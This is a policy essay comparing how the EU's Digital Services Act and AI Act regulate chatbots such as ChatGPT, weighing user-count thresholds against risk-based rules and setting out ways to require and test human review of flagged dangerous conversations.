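Supervision usually costs less per user on a large service than on a small one, so a government has some reason to demand more of the biggest companies. The EU's Digital Services Act does this by counting users, and in August 2026 the European Commission used that count to bring ChatGPT under the law's strictest rules. The AI Act instead sorts most systems by their use and potential harm, and each approach misses services that the other would cover.

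### The 45 million threshold

The DSA's strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. That is about a tenth of the population, and the Commission must adjust the number if the population changes by 5% or more, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022). A service that reaches the threshold becomes subject to these duties four months after the Commission designates it.

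A designated company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. These include illegal content, threats to elections and public security, and serious damage to people's physical or mental well-being. The company must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, pay for a yearly independent audit, and let approved researchers study its data. If it breaks the law, it can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*.

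### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot the European Commission had designated under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The company had reported about 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than a third of the population. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer figure of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September, over four times the designation threshold.

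The Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, calling it a "hybrid service" because it can search the web while answering a question, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026). OpenAI did not contest this, according to Olaizola Rosenblat's *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026).

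Both user figures cover only people who use ChatGPT's search features. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people experience ChatGPT through its chat function, which doesn't necessarily search the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment, but the Commission has not yet decided. Someone who talks to ChatGPT about suicide may never trigger a web search. If the chat function fell outside the assessment, OpenAI could leave out the conversations that most need supervision.

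Elon Musk's social network X left its built-in chatbot, Grok, out of all three of its annual risk reports, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok alter photographs of real people, and at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children spread on X. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. The European Commission's investigation of X, which began in January 2026, could establish how much a company may exclude from its reports.

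### What the designation requires by way of staff

The designation will require OpenAI to employ some people, but none of them needs to read a conversation. The company must have a compliance department, independent of its operations, with at least one qualified officer. Its head must be a senior manager who reports directly to top management and can't be removed without top management's approval. The compliance officers can warn top management about a risk but can't overrule it.

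The designation sets no number of reviewers and doesn't require anyone to review flagged chats. The DSA's rules on moderation staff depend on a service's category, covering platforms but not search engines. Reddit, which the Commission designated as a platform on the same day, will therefore have to publish how many moderators it has for each EU language. OpenAI reported nearly three times as many users but won't have to publish this, because its service was designated as a search engine.

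The duty to reduce risks could still lead to more reviewers. The law's examples of suitable measures include more resources for moderation and closer supervision of the company's own activities. If OpenAI's assessment showed that its software missed many people in crisis, the Commission could argue that software alone was not an effective measure.

Any such argument would probably take years. The Commission fined Temu, a shopping platform, two years after designating it, according to PPC Land (2026). The public may not see OpenAI's first risk assessment until 2028, because a company has three months after receiving its audit report to publish the assessment.

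Companies choose their own auditors, which could make the audits too lenient. But Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub's auditor has rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. Pornhub still refuses to introduce site-wide age checks, so even a critical audit may change little unless the Commission acts on it.

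Article 18 of the DSA deals more directly with violent threats, and it applies to hosting services of any size. A hosting service, meaning one that stores information for its users, must promptly tell the authorities if it learns of something that makes it suspect a crime threatening a person's life or safety. The crime has to be likely but not imminent, which is a lower bar than OpenAI applied to Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025.

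It is unsettled whether stored chats make ChatGPT a hosting service. OpenAI offers a form for reporting illegal content under the DSA's rules for hosting services, which suggests that it accepts the label for at least part of ChatGPT. Even for hosting services, Article 18 covers only what a company already knows and doesn't require it to look for threats.

### How the AI Act treats reach

The AI Act's test for high-risk systems doesn't depend on the number of users. But when the Commission is deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list, it must consider how widely people use such systems or are likely to, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7*. The Commission can add a use only if it poses at least as much risk as those already on the list, however many people are involved.

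The Act has a separate category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A model can therefore fall into this category before it has many users.

The Commission can also place a model in the category by its own decision. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* lists the number of business and end users among the criteria for this decision, along with the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The number of users is therefore one piece of evidence about risk under the AI Act, while under the DSA the Commission can designate a service only if it meets the user threshold.

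A simple formula shows how the approaches differ:

expected harm = number of users × chance of serious harm to each user × severity of the harm

A user threshold measures only how many people use a system, while a list of risky uses is a rough guide to how likely and how severe harm would be.

### Reasons to count users

If two services are equally dangerous to each user, the one with ten times the users will do about ten times the harm. The number of users is also the easiest factor to find out. A regulator can learn it from the company within weeks, while estimating the chance of harm takes research that nobody has done for most chatbots.

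The number of users matters more when one fault can reach all of them. A company can give all its users a new version of its model within days. If the new version seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would harm about 15,900 people on a service with 159 million users and 20 on a service with 200,000. The larger company would probably hear complaints sooner, but by then the fault could have reached far more people.

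Some harms appear only across a whole population. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects the visibility of publishers. A reader who takes an answer from ChatGPT and skips the newspaper's website has suffered no obvious harm, and no reviewer would flag the conversation. If a hundred million readers did the same, newspapers could lose much of their income. Only a very large service can do this kind of damage, and overseers are unlikely to detect it unless they examine usage in aggregate.

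A large service can also measure small changes in risk. Suppose a new model raises the number of serious harms from 10 to 12 per million users. On a service with 100 million users, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,200, which is too large an increase to be chance. On a service with 200,000 users, the expected number rises from 2 to 2.4, which nobody could distinguish from chance. It is therefore reasonable to require much better statistics from the large service.

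Big companies can usually pay more, but having many users doesn't guarantee a high income. Wikipedia is on the DSA's list of very large services but is run by a non-profit. The DSA accounts for this in the fee it charges to cover the Commission's costs. The fee rises with the number of users but can't exceed 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income, so a company that makes no profit should pay nothing. A staffing duty would be harder to cap this way, because users in danger need help whether or not the company is profitable.

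### Two services with 100 harms a month

In a hypothetical comparison, a general chatbot with 100 million users contributes to one serious harm a month for every million users, while a companion chatbot with 200,000 users, many of them lonely or depressed, contributes to one a month for every 2,000.

| | General chatbot | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 200,000 |
| Monthly risk to each user | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
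| Serious harms a month | 100 | 100 |

If each serious case takes ten hours to speak to the user, contact relatives and investigate what went wrong, each company has 1,000 hours of work a month. At six productive hours a day, each needs about eight people. The general chatbot has 500 times as many users but needs no more staff to handle serious cases.

The general chatbot would need more people to find the cases, however. If both services had the same false positive rate and equally active users, it would produce about 500 times as many false alarms.

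A person who uses the companion chatbot for a year has about a 1 in 170 chance of serious harm, compared with about 1 in 83,000 for the general chatbot. Eight capable people could respond to the companion chatbot's monthly cases, but a 1 in 170 risk suggests that something is wrong with the product. The company should probably have to change how the chatbot behaves or restrict who can use it, even if its staff handle every case well.

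The companion wouldn't reach the DSA's threshold until it had 225 times as many users. At the same rate of harm, it would then contribute to 22,500 serious harms a month. The general chatbot would have contributed to only 45 a month when it reached the threshold.

But some of the general chatbot's users may face a similar danger. Suppose all 100 of its monthly harms happen to 200,000 users in crisis, 0.2% of the total. Their risk is 1 in 2,000, as high as for the companion's users. The company could still truthfully report an average risk of one in a million, so a regulator should ask about particular groups as well as the average user.

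### Problems with a user threshold

Small differences in size can have large legal effects. Roblox, a gaming platform, reported 46.6 million EU users when the Commission designated it, and the pornography site XNXX is listed at exactly 45 million. A service with 44.9 million has none of the extra duties, although its users face much the same risks. A company near the threshold therefore has a reason to count its users cautiously or delay its growth. Leaving the list takes longer than joining it, because a service must stay below the threshold for a full year.

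The counts are open to dispute. The Commission uses numbers that the companies provide (Euronews, 2025) and publishes them without endorsing the method behind them. OpenAI says that nobody should rely on its figure for any other purpose. The Commission designated WhatsApp based on 51.7 million users of its Channels feature, so the result can depend heavily on which features count. These uncertainties could change the outcome for a service near the threshold, though not for ChatGPT, which is far above it. The Commission can, however, demand an explanation of the method and use other evidence.

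A threshold also gives very different services much the same duties. The DSA requires very large services that recommend content to offer an option that isn't based on profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat finds this fairly simple for Roblox, which ranks games on a page, but unclear for ChatGPT. Even with its memory of past chats turned off, ChatGPT adapts its answers to what the user reveals in the conversation. OpenAI will have to work out how to comply with a rule designed for ranked lists, while the law sets no standard for reviewing flagged threats.

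User thresholds work worst for models that reach people through other companies. If 1,000 apps with 100,000 users each run on the same model, a fault in the model could reach 100 million people, even though each app is far below the DSA's threshold of 45 million users. According to Agence Europe, the Commission has indicated that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company built them into an already designated service. That could cover a chatbot inside a large social network, but not a model used by 1,000 small apps. The AI Act's count of business and end users suits this case better because it applies to the model rather than to each app.

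### Rules that use both measures

The DSA already combines size with severity to some extent. The user count determines which companies must assess their risks, and the assessment must reflect the severity and likelihood of those risks. This is reasonable for ChatGPT, but it doesn't cover the companion chatbot. China's rules start with the type of service and require an assessment at 100,000 monthly users, so they would cover the chatbot.

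In September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which also assigns duties first by type of service. According to Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act*, it would impose duties including testing, monitoring and parental controls on companion and general conversational chatbots. Micro and small enterprises would be exempt from some of the monitoring duties. EU law generally defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. A company of that size could easily run a companion chatbot with 200,000 users, and the exemption would then remove some monitoring where the risk to each child might be greatest.

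The exemption is based on the assumption that a small company can do only limited harm, which is a poor assumption about software. The Digital Omnibus extends some of the AI Act's concessions to somewhat larger firms for a better reason, which is to keep growing companies from facing the full rules all at once. Such concessions make sense for paperwork but are much harder to justify for noticing that a child is in danger.

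A combined rule could apply if either the total harm or the risk to each user is high. Suppose it covered any service with more than 50 expected serious harms a month, or more than one for every 100,000 users. The general chatbot would exceed the first threshold, and the companion would exceed both. A new companion with 20,000 users and the same risk would exceed only the second, because it would contribute to just 10 harms a month. Services with a high total would need enough people to handle the cases, and those with a high rate would have to change the product.

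This rule is hard to apply because regulators don't know the rates in advance. A company that searches carefully will find more harm than one that doesn't, and the rule could punish it for searching. Regulators would therefore have to start with what they can see, such as whether a service offers companionship, attracts children or gives advice on mental health, and could then adjust the duty as evidence comes in. A user threshold would still be useful as a second test, because a service with tens of millions of users should have to measure its risks whatever its purpose.

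The EU could reconsider its own threshold. On 4 December 2026 the Commission began collecting evidence for an evaluation of the DSA that will examine the range of services it covers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). The Commission aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027.

### Provider or deployer

OpenAI is both the provider and the deployer of ChatGPT, so it can't pass the duty to anyone else. Responsibility is less obvious when a start-up builds a companion app on another company's model. The start-up, as deployer, knows the account, can read the user's earlier conversations and can contact the user. The provider can retrain the model and may be able to see that the same dangerous reply is appearing in hundreds of apps. Each company should be responsible for what it can do, which is roughly how the AI Act divides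 oversight of high-risk systems.

The EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes also takes into account who controls the system. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) suggest that a provider that keeps effective control of its system, for instance by offering it through a web interface, might have to track and report misuse. Less is expected of a provider that can't do this because it has released its model for anyone to download. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such images.

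That division suits deepfakes, because the provider is usually best placed to build the filters. But a suicidal user needs someone to respond, and the deployer is usually better placed to do that. In such cases, the deployer should have the main duty, and the provider should have to look for faults across all the apps that use its model. The provider's duty should grow with the total number of people those apps reach, since a fault in the model could affect all of them.

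Small deployers would struggle to do this alone. If each of the 1,000 apps had the general chatbot's rate of harm, each would see about one serious case a year. Each app's reviewer would get almost no practice, and together the apps would need a thousand people on call at any hour. They could instead pay the provider or a specialist company to review their flagged chats, and a shared team would handle about 100 serious cases a month.

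Sharing reviewers reduces users' privacy, because another company would read their conversations. It could also make responsibility unclear, with the deployer and the provider each assuming the other is watching. The law could prevent this by keeping the deployer answerable to its users even if it pays someone else to review conversations.

If a deployer runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the provider can't see the conversations, so the deployer has to find the faults as well as handle the cases. If someone runs such a model at home for private use, there is legally no deployer, so nobody would have a duty to supervise those conversations.

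## How a regulator could write and check the requirement

After deciding which company must supervise a chatbot, lawmakers still have to define adequate supervision in terms an inspector can check. They could set the number of reviewers, their working conditions, the speed of response or the share of serious cases a company may miss. They could also leave the standard open and require the company to publish figures and submit to audits. A company can meet any of these requirements on paper while protecting few people, so the regulator also needs to know what evidence would reveal this failure.

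### Five kinds of rule

| Rule | What the deployer has to do | How it could comply only on paper | What would expose this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount or ratio | Employ a set number of reviewers | Count people who mostly do other work, or rush the cases | Logs of who opened each case and for how long |
| Working conditions | Give reviewers time, a limited workload and the power to intervene | Leave cases open until the minimum time has passed, or discourage people from intervening | Activity during each review, and how often managers reverse reviewers |
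| Response time | Have people free when a case or call comes in | Send an automatic reply, or close cases unread | The time until somebody acted, and a second look at closed cases |
| Miss rate | Catch a set share of serious cases | Test itself on easy or familiar cases | Test cases from outsiders, and incidents that nobody flagged |
| Disclosure with audit | Publish figures and let an auditor check them | Choose flattering measures and a lenient auditor | Raw records that the regulator can analyse again |

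A headcount is the easiest of these to check, but it has the weakest connection to safety. A vague definition of "reviewer" might let OpenAI count the contractors who rate ChatGPT's style for Project Lily, and even a strict one would let a company rush the reviewers it has. California's legislators avoided the counting problem by replacing their robotaxi ratio with a duty to respond to requests for help, but an inspector then needs records of how long each request waited.

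A law could set a minimum reading time to stop companies from rushing reviewers, but this can waste a lot of reviewers' time. In the hypothetical service with 54,500 flagged cases a day and 757 reviewers, if half the cases are plainly harmless after one minute, a five-minute minimum would keep the equivalent of about 300 reviewers looking all day at cases they had already decided. Banning targets for cases per hour would waste less time and still protect reviewers' judgement. Inspectors would have to talk to reviewers privately, because managers can convey a target without writing it down.

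It is also hard to tell whether reviewers can intervene in practice. An inspector can confirm that the software lets reviewers suspend an account, but if none has been suspended for a year, there may have been no need, or reviewers may have learned that their managers dislike suspensions.

Response times are easy to measure, as with California's 30-second rule for emergency calls. But a reviewer with a long queue can meet a deadline by dismissing cases quickly, so somebody should reread a sample of the dismissed cases.

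A limit on the miss rate comes closest to what the public wants, and it lets the company choose its mix of people and software. But nobody knows how many serious cases a company has missed, so the regulator has to estimate the rate with test cases. Disclosure, such as the DSA's staff counts, is the weakest requirement on its own, because a company can publish poor figures and change nothing.

### Checklists and experiments

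*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether a company complies with Article 14 of the AI Act. The first is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm, for example, that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. The second is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs and correctly override them.

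Checklists are inexpensive and show companies what the regulator expects, but a company can meet every item and still be unable to catch a mistake. Cigna could probably have met most of them, since its reviewers were qualified doctors who had the authority to approve claims and who signed the denials. In June 2025 OpenAI also had trained reviewers and a procedure for escalating difficult cases.

Experiments measure whether oversight works, but they need people who know how to run studies, and the results may not apply to a different workplace. Langer and colleagues add that nobody has settled how often to repeat them, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. They are particularly concerned about small businesses that can't afford a compliance department. They suggest, as one solution, starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the result is unclear.

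A study of a chatbot's reviewers costs about the same whether the service has one million users or a hundred million, so cost is a weak objection to an experiment on a very large chatbot. The need to repeat the study is a bigger problem, because a yearly study will be out of date for most of the year if the company replaces its model every few months.

Without a concrete standard, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, and a company could defend whatever it had done as the best available option. A regulator can make this harder by having the company commit to a standard before the test, including which cases its staff should catch and what it will do if they don't.

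### Hiding known cases in the queue

In a *seeded test*, testers write conversations they know to be dangerous, mix them with reviewers' real cases and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, using software that adds a picture of a weapon to the scan of a real bag. The screener learns afterwards that it was a test.

Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that reviewers catch at least 90% of the serious cases they see. By the 3/n rule, 30 seeded cases are enough if the reviewers catch all of them. But reviewers whose true catch rate is 95% would have only about a 21% chance of catching all 30, so a test this small would fail many good teams. With 300 cases, the regulator could allow up to 20 misses with the same confidence, and a team with a 95% catch rate would pass more than 90% of the time.

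The test needs harmless cases too, such as a novelist's murder scene, because a reviewer who reported everybody would otherwise get full marks. Typing the cases into the chatbot from test accounts tests both the detector and the reviewers, while putting them straight into the reviewers' queue tests only the reviewers. If the detector catches 90% of serious cases and the reviewers catch 85% of those they see, the company catches 76.5% overall, but it could report 85% if it tested only the reviewers.

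Seeding takes little reviewer time on a large service. If testers added 55 cases a day to the hypothetical service's 54,500, reviewers would spend less than five hours a day on them in total. A noticeable rise in dangerous cases could make reviewers more alert than usual, but 55 a day is too few to cause one. Each reviewer would see about two test cases a month, so the results would measure the whole operation and be nearly useless for ranking individuals. This is an advantage if the aim is to avoid blaming the person nearest to a failure.

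Guidance from Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a version of this for high-risk systems. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to test and train the people who will oversee the system. In one example, the software proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one.

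AESIA limits forced errors to test environments because a deliberate mistake in a live system could cause real errors. This is clearly right for insulin systems, but people who know they are being tested may be more careful than at the end of a normal shift. A chatbot company could test people more safely during normal work if its software revealed the test before anyone contacted the police.

The forced-error function is a good test, but a company could produce the documents the guidance suggests and never find out how many errors its staff catch. The suggested documents include manuals describing the function but not the results of using it, and the guidance isn't binding.

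Seeded tests have two other limits. Testers can include only dangers they have thought of, so a test from early 2025 might have contained many threats of violence but no users slowly losing touch with reality. Testers also need an agreed right answer. Most people would agree that a reviewer should alert managers to a detailed plan to attack a school, but a panel of experts might split over whether managers should call the police about a teenager's violent role-play. In such cases, a test can measure only how often managers agree with the panel.

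### Utah's acne prescriptions

A regulator can require a lot of human review at first and less as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health, a start-up whose app has prescribed acne treatments there since 5 October 2026. Patients scan their faces and give their medical history, and the software chooses from eight creams and gels. Doctors check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before a pharmacy receives them. They check the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, after the app has sent them to a pharmacy. From then on, they check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

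The software must reach 100 patients and meet performance standards before it can move to the second stage. Two independent doctors review each prescription in the first stage, and they must agree with the software at least 95% of the time, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The software must also have missed no "hard stops", which are cases it has to block or hand to a doctor, such as a pregnant patient or a child. The state must approve each move to lighter review, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to checking every prescription.

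Suppose the doctors find no errors in the first 100 cases. Assuming they would have noticed any error, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3%. After 500 cases without an error, the limit falls to 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne cream, but up to 60 of the next 10,000 patients could still get a wrong prescription.

Utah's standard is looser than this because it allows disagreement in 5% of cases. If doctors disagreed with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. Nolla says its software agreed with doctors in more than 96% of internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. If the true rate of agreement were 96%, the company would have about a 79% chance of getting at least 95 agreements in its first 100 cases.

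The hard-stop requirement is stricter but harder to test, because only patients who should trigger a hard stop can test it. If 5 of the first 100 patients were in this group, software that missed 45% of hard stops would still have a 5% chance of catching all five. With 25 such patients among the first 500, catching all of them would show only that the miss rate was probably below 11%. Seeded cases would help, since a tester could submit 300 made-up pregnant patients and children in an afternoon. Nolla tested over 10,000 cases before the launch, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, and a regulator would want to know how many were hard stops.

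Five hundred cases are too few to reliably detect rare harm. If one patient in 10,000 had a severe reaction, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing one. The cases also don't show how the software handles patients who lie to it. Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions in an earlier Utah pilot. An outside test found possible weaknesses when people tried to trick it, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state thinks Doctronic's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

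Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals Doctronic's software recommended in its first five months, and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the rest. The State of Utah says clinicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. If doctors agree with one another only about nine times in ten, a 95% standard could reject software that is as good as a doctor. It could also pass software that makes the same mistakes as doctors.

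Who does the reviewing can also affect the result. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that Doctronic's figures come from a small sample that its own doctors reviewed. The state has started an independent evaluation. For Nolla, a doctor chosen by the state's medical licensing board oversees the reviews. This is a sensible improvement, since a company's own doctors know that their findings could delay its launch.

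Utah also now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before Doctronic can move that group to lighter review, whereas it originally required 250 in total. Under the old rule, common drugs could have made up nearly all of the 250, and a rarely prescribed drug could have moved to lighter review almost untested. A chatbot regulator would have the same reason to test each language and each kind of danger separately.

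The last stage would catch serious patterns more reliably than single mistakes. If Nolla wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and 5 were wrong, a 10% sample would have about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. The consumer group Public Citizen objects to this kind of design in general because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" (*Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy*, 2026). The objection is strongest when the software changes. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, warns that once people have accepted a system, its vendor may be able to alter it significantly with less scrutiny. A company that earns lighter review for one version of its software should therefore have to earn it again after a major change.

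Utah's pilot is small enough that the state can order doctors to resume checking everything. Doing the same for the hypothetical chatbot would take 278,000 reviewers, so its regulator would need a different fallback, such as making the company return to an earlier model.

### Caps on each reviewer's cases

*The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026) proposes stricter limits on how people review AI output in fields where mistakes have severe consequences. Reviewers would have a maximum number of cases a day, could not approve cases in batches, and would have to rotate between types of task. Cigna's doctors reportedly signed denials in bulk, which a ban on batch approval would have prevented. But they could still have clicked through the same denials one at a time without reading them, so the ban would have little effect without the daily cap.

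Naito reasons that the law will keep holding people responsible, that a person can check only a limited amount, and that companies will keep producing more AI output. Since the first two can't change, the only way to prevent unlimited losses is to limit output to what people can check. Better AI doesn't solve the problem, because people check a more reliable system less carefully. Reviewers may also get so used to the style of AI writing that they stop noticing errors, which is the reason for rotating tasks.

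A lower error rate may not be enough if the number of decisions rises, as one of Naito's examples shows. An agency that reviews 1,000 drug applications a year and wrongly approves 0.1% of them lets through one harmful drug. If AI raises the number of applications to 100,000 and cuts the error rate to 0.01%, the agency lets through ten. The error count leaves out the benefits of the additional good drugs, so it can't by itself settle whether a society would accept ten harmful approvals in exchange for thousands of new treatments.

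The assumption of fixed capacity holds for one person, but a company can hire more people. Software can also reduce what people have to check, as the hypothetical service's detector does. Naito replies that somebody still has to check the software, but the sample needed for that doesn't have to grow with use. Naito also excludes everyday low-risk uses and fields where statistics can provide an outside standard of what is correct. Seeded tests provide such a standard for many of a chatbot's dangerous conversations, so the argument fits difficult medical or legal judgements better than flagged threats.

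A cap on reviewers' caseloads could also lead a company to flag fewer cases. Suppose a law limited the hypothetical service's reviewers to 60 cases a day each, down from the 72 they can fit in at five minutes a case. The company would need about 150 more reviewers. It could instead make its detector less sensitive, so that flags fell from 54,500 to about 45,400 a day. That would meet the cap, but the company would miss more people in danger. A regulator that sets a cap therefore also has to measure the miss rate.

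### The limit on enforceable penalties

Bauer, who argued that regulators can observe only procedure, proposes a different solution based on contracts. The "penalty" in Bauer's model is money that a company promises to pay a client if its AI-assisted work fails, not a regulator's fine. A client can't see whether the company still has people who can catch the AI's mistakes. But a company with such people will rarely have to pay, so it can afford to promise more than a company without them. A larger promise is therefore evidence that the company has these people.

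The promised payment has to be larger than the client's loss, because the client can't always prove that the work failed. If the chance of proving it is θ, the company has to promise at least 1/θ times the loss. With a 68% chance of proof, a client who could lose €100,000 needs a promise of about €147,000. The chance of proof falls if the company checks its work with the same AI model that produced it, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

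Courts often refuse to enforce payments far above the actual loss. English courts are more flexible if the payment protects a legitimate interest. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park because the operator had an interest in making its parking scheme work. Bauer supposes that a court might also recognise an interest in keeping skilled people behind an AI system. The court would see such an interest only if companies were already making promises large enough to pay for those people, and companies would make them only if they expected courts to enforce them. This gives a loop:

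next m = 1 + λ × F(m)

Here m is the multiple of the loss that companies and clients expect courts to enforce, λ is the most that courts would add to the loss, and F(m) is the share of cases in which a promise of m times the loss is large enough. Bauer sets λ at 3 for England. If companies and clients start out expecting a multiple above about 1.77, their expectations rise to 4. If they start out expecting less, their expectations fall to 1, and no promise can then be large enough because proof is never certain. If insurers stopped covering AI work for long enough, expectations could fall below 1.77 and stay there even after insurers returned.

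A proof checker has verified the core of the mathematics, so the doubts are about the assumptions. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the interest the model depends on, and a single ruling against it would remove the effect in that court's country. The figure of 1.77 depends on the values chosen, and other values give about 1.6 to 2.2. Companies can also avoid the courts' limit by writing the contract differently, for example by setting a price that drops if the work fails.

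Even if every assumption held, the model would suit a law firm's clients better than a chatbot's users. Users don't negotiate their contracts and many pay nothing, and the victims at Tumbler Ridge had no contract with OpenAI that their families could enforce. The relationship between fines and the chance of proving a violation is more widely useful. If a regulator can prove one violation in ten, a fine has to be about ten times the harm to deter a company that weighs only the expected cost. If good records raise the chance to one in two, a fine of twice the harm is enough. A legal cap on fines is therefore less of a problem if companies must keep logs and take tests that make failures easy to prove.

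### A specimen rule for a chatbot

A regulator could combine several of these methods. The following example rule covers threats to life on the hypothetical service with 50 million conversations a day. A legislature could reasonably choose other numbers.

1. The company names a senior manager who is responsible for supervision. A person decides each flagged case separately, and the company sets no targets for speed. A manager who overrules a reviewer's advice to warn someone must record the reason.
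2. Reviewers open the most urgent tenth of flagged cases within 15 minutes and the rest within 24 hours. The company hires as many people as this takes.
3. Each month, testers whom the regulator appoints send 300 dangerous conversations and 300 harmless but alarming ones through test accounts. The company must catch at least 240 of the dangerous ones.
4. After six passes in a row, the tests take place every three months. Monthly tests resume if the company changes its model, cuts its reviewers by more than a quarter, or learns that a user it had flagged has killed someone or died by suicide.
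5. A company that fails has one month to improve before a second test. If it fails again, it must stop accepting new users and either return to the last version that passed or switch off the feature responsible, until it passes.

The first part stays the same whatever the size of the service, but the second requires more staff as the number of flagged cases grows. The urgent tenth would be about 5,450 cases a day, or 227 in an average hour, which would occupy 19 reviewers. An hour with twice as many cases would need 38. The company could move reviewers from less urgent cases during busy hours, so few would be paid to wait. It could employ fewer reviewers if a better detector raised fewer false alarms.

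If a company reaches the pass mark of 240, the regulator can be at least 95% confident that it catches at least 75% of dangerous conversations like those in the test. A company that catches 85% would almost always pass, and one that catches 70% would almost never pass. If the detector and the reviewers each caught 90% of what reached them, the company would catch 81% overall and pass about seven times in ten. Because such a company could fail through bad luck, the rule allows a second test before the restrictions apply.

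A 75% standard would allow up to 1,250 missed cases a day out of 5,000. Many people would find that shocking, but a company whose detector catches 90% of cases could not meet a 95% standard however many reviewers it hired. The regulator could raise the standard as detectors improve.

The 300 harmless conversations would show whether reviewers overreact, but they are too few to protect people from wrongful police visits. Even if reviewers wrongly reported none of the 300, the true error rate could be nearly 1%. With 50,000 false alarms a day, the service could then wrongly report nearly 500 people daily. Outside auditors should therefore examine real police referrals. OpenAI made just over 200 in three months, few enough for auditors to check them all.

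If each test conversation took an hour to write and run at $40 an hour, the monthly tests would cost about $288,000 a year, or 0.3% of the $88 million the service spends on reviewers. For a companion chatbot with 200,000 users, the same tests would cost $1.44 per user each year, so small companies might need to share testers or take fewer tests.

The rule doesn't require anyone to read ordinary private chats, which would help it survive a legal challenge. But this also means the company might not discover a new kind of danger until users complain or someone is hurt.

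### Objections to the specimen rule

Supporters of minimum staffing would say that a small team could pass every monthly test and still be overwhelmed when a faulty model put thousands of people in danger on the same day. The San Francisco blackout supports their argument, since a test in an ordinary month would not have shown that Waymo was unprepared. The regulator could require a reserve of reviewers equal to a fifth of the number needed on an average day. For the hypothetical service, this would add about 150 people and cost roughly $18 million a year.

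Green's supporters would object that testing starts only after the launch and that the public has no say in whether the product should exist. They might also worry that a company would advertise its pass as proof of safety, which would give the public the same false assurance as a reviewer's signature. Requiring a pass before each major release would address the timing objection, but it would not give the public a say, and it would delay any safety improvements in the release.

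Companies that favour automated monitoring would ask why a person must decide every flagged case if software can do it better. They could cite Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that adding people to a more accurate AI system usually made the results worse. These companies would prefer to keep the monthly test and drop the rules about how to pass it. A compromise would let software dismiss a type of flag on its own once it had outperformed the reviewers on seeded cases of that type, while a person still approved any action against a user. If software could safely dismiss half the false alarms, the hypothetical service would need about 350 fewer reviewers.
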